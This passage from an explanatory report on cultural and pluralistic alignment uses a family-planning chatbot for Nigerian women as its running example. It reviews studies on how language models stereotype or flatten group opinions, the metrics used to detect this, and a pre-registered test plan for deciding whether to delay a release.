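Letting users decide avoids these guesses. Many chatbots accept standing instructions, so a user could ask for advice that draws on her faith or leaves it out. If 30 percent of people in the example stated a preference and the rest got the regional default, 86 percent would get the reply they wanted. But many people never change a default, and a woman who shares a phone with her husband may not want her choice saved on it. A chatbot that always agrees with a user's stated values could also fail someone who came to it because she was having doubts.

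A chatbot can present several views without knowing who is asking. It might offer a mourner sympathy, then say that some people find comfort in prayer and others in talking to a friend or counsellor. For a contested moral question, it could explain why people disagree. The developer still has to decide which views to include, in what order and at what length, and some mourners will find a list of options cold.

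These rules work best together. When offering condolences, the chatbot could begin with sympathy that suits almost anyone, then ask whether the person would like something religious. It could choose forms of address by region and describe several views on a contested moral question. It should not use any of the five rules to decide what to say about basic rights.

The family-planning chatbot should be especially careful about using a woman's region to guess what advice suits her. A wrong guess could lead her to discuss contraception with a husband who will hurt her, which is a more serious harm than the discomfort a wrong guess about a condolence may cause. The team could train the model to ask whether she wants to involve her husband before it suggests how.

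### Who chooses the rule

Developers usually make these decisions themselves, though some have consulted the public. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, review several of these consultations. In one, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans which principles its model should follow. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, and Anthropic adopted only one of them in its later models. In another, researchers held group discussions with 44 people, then combined their suggestions into a single set of rules.

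Peter and Devlin mainly object that participants could advise but had no power over the finished model. They also object that most of the projects looked for consensus, which leaves little room for conflicting views. In the example above, a search for principles that both regions accept might produce "be kind to the bereaved". Everyone could vote for that, but it would not settle whether the chatbot should mention God.

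Meta's survey of 15,000 people in countries including India and Brazil shows where participants disagreed but not how they wanted a chatbot to handle the disagreement. A person may prefer a religious reply and still think the chatbot should ask before giving one.

A consultation could show people the five rules, with the share of people each would satisfy and the groups each would fail, and ask which rule they would accept if they did not know which group they belonged to. People would still disagree, and counting their votes would also require a rule. Peter and Devlin argue that the choice of rule should depend on the use, and contrast a chatbot that helps people choose how to vote with a character in a video game. The character can reasonably hold one village's opinions, but a voting adviser that repeated the regional majority's choice wouldn't help anyone make up their own mind.

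The family-planning team could ask the board that controls its interviews to make the choice. The board should include women who disagree with most of their neighbours, since a regional default would fail them most often. It would also need the power to delay the chatbot's release if the trained model did not follow the board's chosen rule.

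## Checking whether a model represents people or stereotypes them

To decide whether to delay a release, the board needs a test that a stereotyping model would fail. The usual test compares the model's average answer with a survey average, and a stereotyping model can easily pass it. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a ten-point question and the other half answers 9. A model that always answers 5 matches the group's average but is off by four points for every person in it.

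### Measures that look past the average

Several measures catch this error:

- The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the smallest average number of points by which the model's answers would have to move to match the spread of people's answers. Here, half the 5s have to move to 1 and half to 9, so the distance is 4.
- The variance ratio divides the variance of the model's answers within a group by the variance of the people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and 0 means that the model gives everyone the same answer. Some researchers use standard deviations instead.
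- The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than their own answers are.

Even these measures can miss a bad model, so a tester also needs the average error per person. The table compares three models of the same divided group:

| Model's answers | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance | Variance ratio | Homogenisation rate | Average error per person |
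|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| 1 or 9 at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 4 |
| The opposite of each person's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 8 |

The last model is eight points wrong about everyone, but only the last column shows it.

Accuracy and variety also conflict. If a model is given only a person's group, predicting the group's average answer gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the group's answers. Predicting a random member's answer doubles that error. Developers who reward only accuracy therefore encourage answers near the group's average, but they would encourage random answers if they rewarded only variety.

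Models often give middling answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will seem to fit any country whose real answers are also near the middle. Fine-tuning on survey answers can make this worse. Nearly all the fine-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Aligned but Flattened* answered "Do not trust very much" every time they were asked about trust in people of another nationality. Among real respondents, 53.8 percent chose "Trust somewhat". *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tried to restore variety by mixing in answers from a model without the later training. This raised its measure of variety from 0.51 to 0.62 but reduced the Wasserstein distance only from 0.54 to 0.51.

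A model can also match a population's average answer to each question but combine the answers in ways people don't. For example, people who want religion to have a stronger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured whether models reproduce such links. In one set-up, a Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of another Western country. But the distance between its pattern of correlations and the American pattern was 1.62, while distances between real populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. A model like this could be right about how many Nigerians are devout and how many approve of contraception, but wrong about how many devout Nigerians approve of it.

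### What happens when a model gets a profile

Many developers try to adapt a chatbot by telling it who the user is. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a model predict what that person thinks. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered the questions with no information about the person, then with a profile listing details such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In a further test, a conversation replaced the profile.

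The researchers measured agreement as the correlation between each person's answers and the model's, averaged over everyone. They defined a group's centre as its median answer to each question.

| Model | Agreement without profile | Agreement with profile | Homogenisation rate with profile | Homogenisation rate with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55%* | 44% |
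| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67%* | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80%* | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81%* | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83%* | 72% |

*Significant for all six characteristics tested.

Profiles improved agreement for five models, but the same five placed people significantly closer to the centres of their groups than they really were. The model's version of a person was closer to the centre than the actual person 55 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. The human baseline is about 50 percent, which is the rate for a random member of the person's group.

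A high rate alone does not prove that a model is using stereotypes, since a model that gives everyone bland answers will also be near the centre of most groups. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a permutation test:

1. Calculate the homogenisation rate for real groups, such as age bands.
2. Shuffle the labels so that each person gets a random age band, and calculate the rate again.
3. Repeat the shuffling 10,000 times.
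4. Call the real rate significant if it is higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

Shuffling keeps the answers but breaks the link between people and their groups. If a model is merely bland, the real and shuffled groups should produce similar rates. Qwen2.5-7B pulled 69 percent of people towards the centre, but its rate was significant for only three of the six characteristics, so blandness may explain much of that pull. A low rate is not necessarily good. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, but it also had the worst agreement of the seven models when given a profile, so its answers may have been far from the centre because they were wrong.

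The study does not show that models ignore evidence about individuals, because the profiles contained none. A human expert who knew only someone's age, job and continent would also guess a typical answer. The results are a good reason not to substitute a profile for a person's own views, even if using the profile improves average accuracy.

### Caricature and flattening

Some models not only guess the typical answer but also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explain about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles in an American survey, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in models' simulated answers. One simple tendency can produce both this error and the seemingly contradictory one, also supported by evidence, of making everyone alike.

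A model that always gives a group's majority answer can erase some differences between groups and exaggerate others. In the Afrobarometer survey, majorities of both women and men said women should decide about having children, though the women's majority was larger. Such a model would show both sexes agreeing unanimously, which erases the difference. Most people in Seychelles agreed but only about a quarter of Malians did, so the model would exaggerate that difference by showing everyone in Seychelles agreeing and every Malian disagreeing. A tester should therefore compare the gaps between groups in the model's answers with the real gaps, as well as checking the variety within each group.

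Models may also learn a community's reputation better than its members' opinions. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, simulated answers for nearly every culture were closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what the participants themselves believed.

### Whether a conversation helps

In the conversation test by Zhong and colleagues, the average homogenisation rate fell from 66 to 44 percent. The conversations mentioned the same kinds of personal details as the profiles, but spread them across requests for career or investment advice. For some models, the rate depended on the length of the conversation. GPT-5.1 still pulled over 80 percent of people towards the centre after three exchanges but only 24 percent after five, while the rate for Qwen2.5-72B changed little.

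The researchers suggest that details about the individual override the stereotype. That may be partly true, but a model's answers can move away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person's views. GPT-5.1's agreement after the conversations was 0.54 for careers and 0.57 for investment, slightly worse than the 0.58 it achieved with no information at all. It is hard to infer much about someone's views on religion or elections from a discussion of spreadsheet courses. In one case, after a conversation about investment, Llama-3.1-8B had to guess how much confidence a Serbian clerk had in elections. It chose "a great deal" but wrote "None at all" in its explanation.

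GPT-5 wrote the users' side of these conversations. The researchers also tried 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three of four models gave answers significantly further from the group centres than when they were given profiles. This is useful support, but the sample is small and the test again measures distance from the centre, not closeness to the person.

The study has other limits. All the questions were in English, and the groups were broad. "Africa" counted as one group, so a Nigerian's answers could be far from the group's centre and still typical of Nigeria. The answer scales may also inflate the agreement scores, because people tend to give higher numbers on ten-point questions than on four-point ones.

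### Agreement that people do not share

A country's average can hide how strongly its people agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measured this agreement with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for finding a group's shared answers when no answer key exists. The method calculates how closely each pair of respondents' answers match, then finds the single pattern that explains most of this agreement and gives more weight to people who fit it. The consensus is the weighted average of the answers, and the share of agreement that the pattern explains shows how strong the consensus is.

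The researchers compared people and models in ten countries. They called Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany "single-culture" because two random residents are likely to share an ethnic group. The "multi-culture" countries were the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru. Ten models, each given six different prompts, produced 60 artificial respondents per country. The table shows four of the 12 subjects. A positive difference in strength means the models agreed with each other more than people did.

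| Subject | Consensus answers that matched, multi / single | Difference in strength, multi / single |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +0.17 / +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −0.03 / −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models' answers mostly matched the human consensus but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models gave similar answers to each other, but these mostly differed from the human consensus. A test that compares only averages could miss the first problem, so it is useful to measure the strength of agreement as well.

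The comparison between the two kinds of country shows less. After the researchers corrected for testing many subjects, only one difference was significant. On happiness and well-being, the models' agreement fell much further short of people's in the single-culture countries. But the questions listed for that subject ask whether a family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter. They concern hardship rather than values, and the difference may have more to do with wealth than ethnicity. The sample also includes no African or South Asian countries, and agreement among ten different models doesn't show how varied any one model's answers would be.

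The method can also make a deeply divided country look united. Suppose half the people answer 1, 9, 1, 9 to four questions and the other half answer 9, 1, 9, 1. A single pattern then explains all the answers, because the halves are exact opposites. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula doesn't distinguish between people who follow the pattern and people who follow its reverse, so it would report a perfect consensus of 5 on every question. Few countries are split so neatly, but anyone using the method should check for people who follow the reverse pattern.

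### Results that change with the format

All these measures depend on a model's answers being stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time on 180 opinion questions with results from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

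The answer options offered to a model can also create a finding. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Without that option, it again favoured some countries. The original result therefore depended on the format. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased, since a model can decline to rank nationalities in a survey and still treat them differently in a task.

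Nguyen and Ahmad propose a check for this problem:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

A value above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models that the test is supposed to detect. Values were above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent). Newer models may answer more consistently, but a tester can easily check this by repeating each question in several formats.

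### Models that may have seen the answers

World Values Survey results are public, so a model may have learned them in pretraining and would then appear to understand a population when it was partly recalling a table. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested for such recall. In 180 requests that named a survey and a question, models always replied that they could not reliably recall the published figures. When the researchers made them guess, naming the survey improved accuracy by only 0.54 points in one comparison and 1.57 in another. The models had evidently not memorised the tables, but they may have learned the approximate results.

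Questions from new polls are a better safeguard than asking models what they remember. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) used 250 questions from polls in nine countries, all conducted in October and early November 2026, after every model in the study had been trained. New questions are also necessary when a developer has fine-tuned a model on an older survey; otherwise, the test may only show that the model has learned those questions.

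### Stated values and behaviour

A model that gives stable, accurate survey answers may still give advice based on other values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their decisions in 3,000 real-life dilemmas and found only a weak connection. People in the study showed a similar gap, so some inconsistency is normal. But every pair of models made almost identical decisions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, while people varied widely. A developer could switch models without offering users more variety.

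The type of test can change which country a model seems to resemble. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with claims from a debate website. Each pair's answers tended to lean the same way as people in its home country, but the study included only claims on which the two pairs disagreed, which would exaggerate the difference between them. Nguyen and Ahmad, however, found both Chinese and American models in the self-expressive half of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Neither study tested what the models would tell a woman who asks for help.

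### A test plan

The family-planning team should therefore use several tests and decide in advance what would count as failure. For example:

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Estimate local opinion on questions from a different survey | Estimates for subgroups are no better than using the national average for everyone |
| Answer women's own questions in their languages | Advice changes with a woman's region or religion after she has stated her own view |
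| Have each group of women judge the replies | Fewer than 134 of 200 women in any group would use the advice |
| Have women who disagree with their national majority judge the replies | Fewer than 134 of these 200 women would use the advice |

The team should use survey questions that are new to the model and ask each one in several formats. It could also keep some of its own interviews private so that it has material the model hasn't seen. If the estimates differ more between formats than between the groups the team wants to compare, the team should not draw conclusions from those estimates.

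An improved average can hide harm to a subgroup. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved overall agreement but reduced it for one Nigerian persona in every model family. In one Qwen model, agreement for that persona fell from 51.5 to 37.6 out of 100. The team should publish the worst group's result next to the average, and report how much the model's answers vary within each group.

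For the language test, women should bring questions they would really ask, in Hausa, Yoruba or any other language they use, including mixtures with English. The team can then change one detail at a time. Suppose a woman from Kano writes that she has already chosen an implant and wants to know about side effects. If the team changes "Kano" to "Lagos", the medical advice should stay the same, and neither reply should tell her to ask her husband first. This tests directly for stereotyping because the woman has stated her choice, so the model does not need to infer her views from her region.

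Women who disagree with the majority need their own sample, because a random sample would include too few of them. The team should find them with a short screening question and recruit enough to report their answers separately. It should ask them whether they would use the model's advice, rather than whether the advice sounds typically Nigerian, which is closer to what PLURAL's evaluators judged. People should make these judgements, because models have done poorly as substitute raters.

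The minimum is 134 out of 200 so that a pass gives good evidence that more than 60 percent of a group would use the advice. A score of 134 is 67 percent, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points, which puts the low end just above 60 percent. If 80 percent of every group would use the advice, the chatbot will almost certainly pass. If only 70 percent would, each group has about a 16 percent chance of falling below the minimum by chance, so with six groups the chatbot would fail nearly two times in three. The board may want larger samples or a different minimum, but it should choose before seeing any results. A single dangerous reply, such as one that exposes a woman's secret to a violent husband, should count as a failure whatever the percentages are.

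Someone judging a dataset can apply the same plan to two otherwise identical models, only one of which is trained on the dataset. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from the data. Before training, they should also check whether people within each group disagree as much in the dataset as they do in a good survey.

Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans publicly in advance. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows why. Its simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than white respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. Researchers who could choose their test after seeing the results might have reported only the correlation. If the chatbot fails, the team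 should publish the result and test the revised version with new questions and new women, because repeated adjustments can help a model pass an old test without improving its advice.
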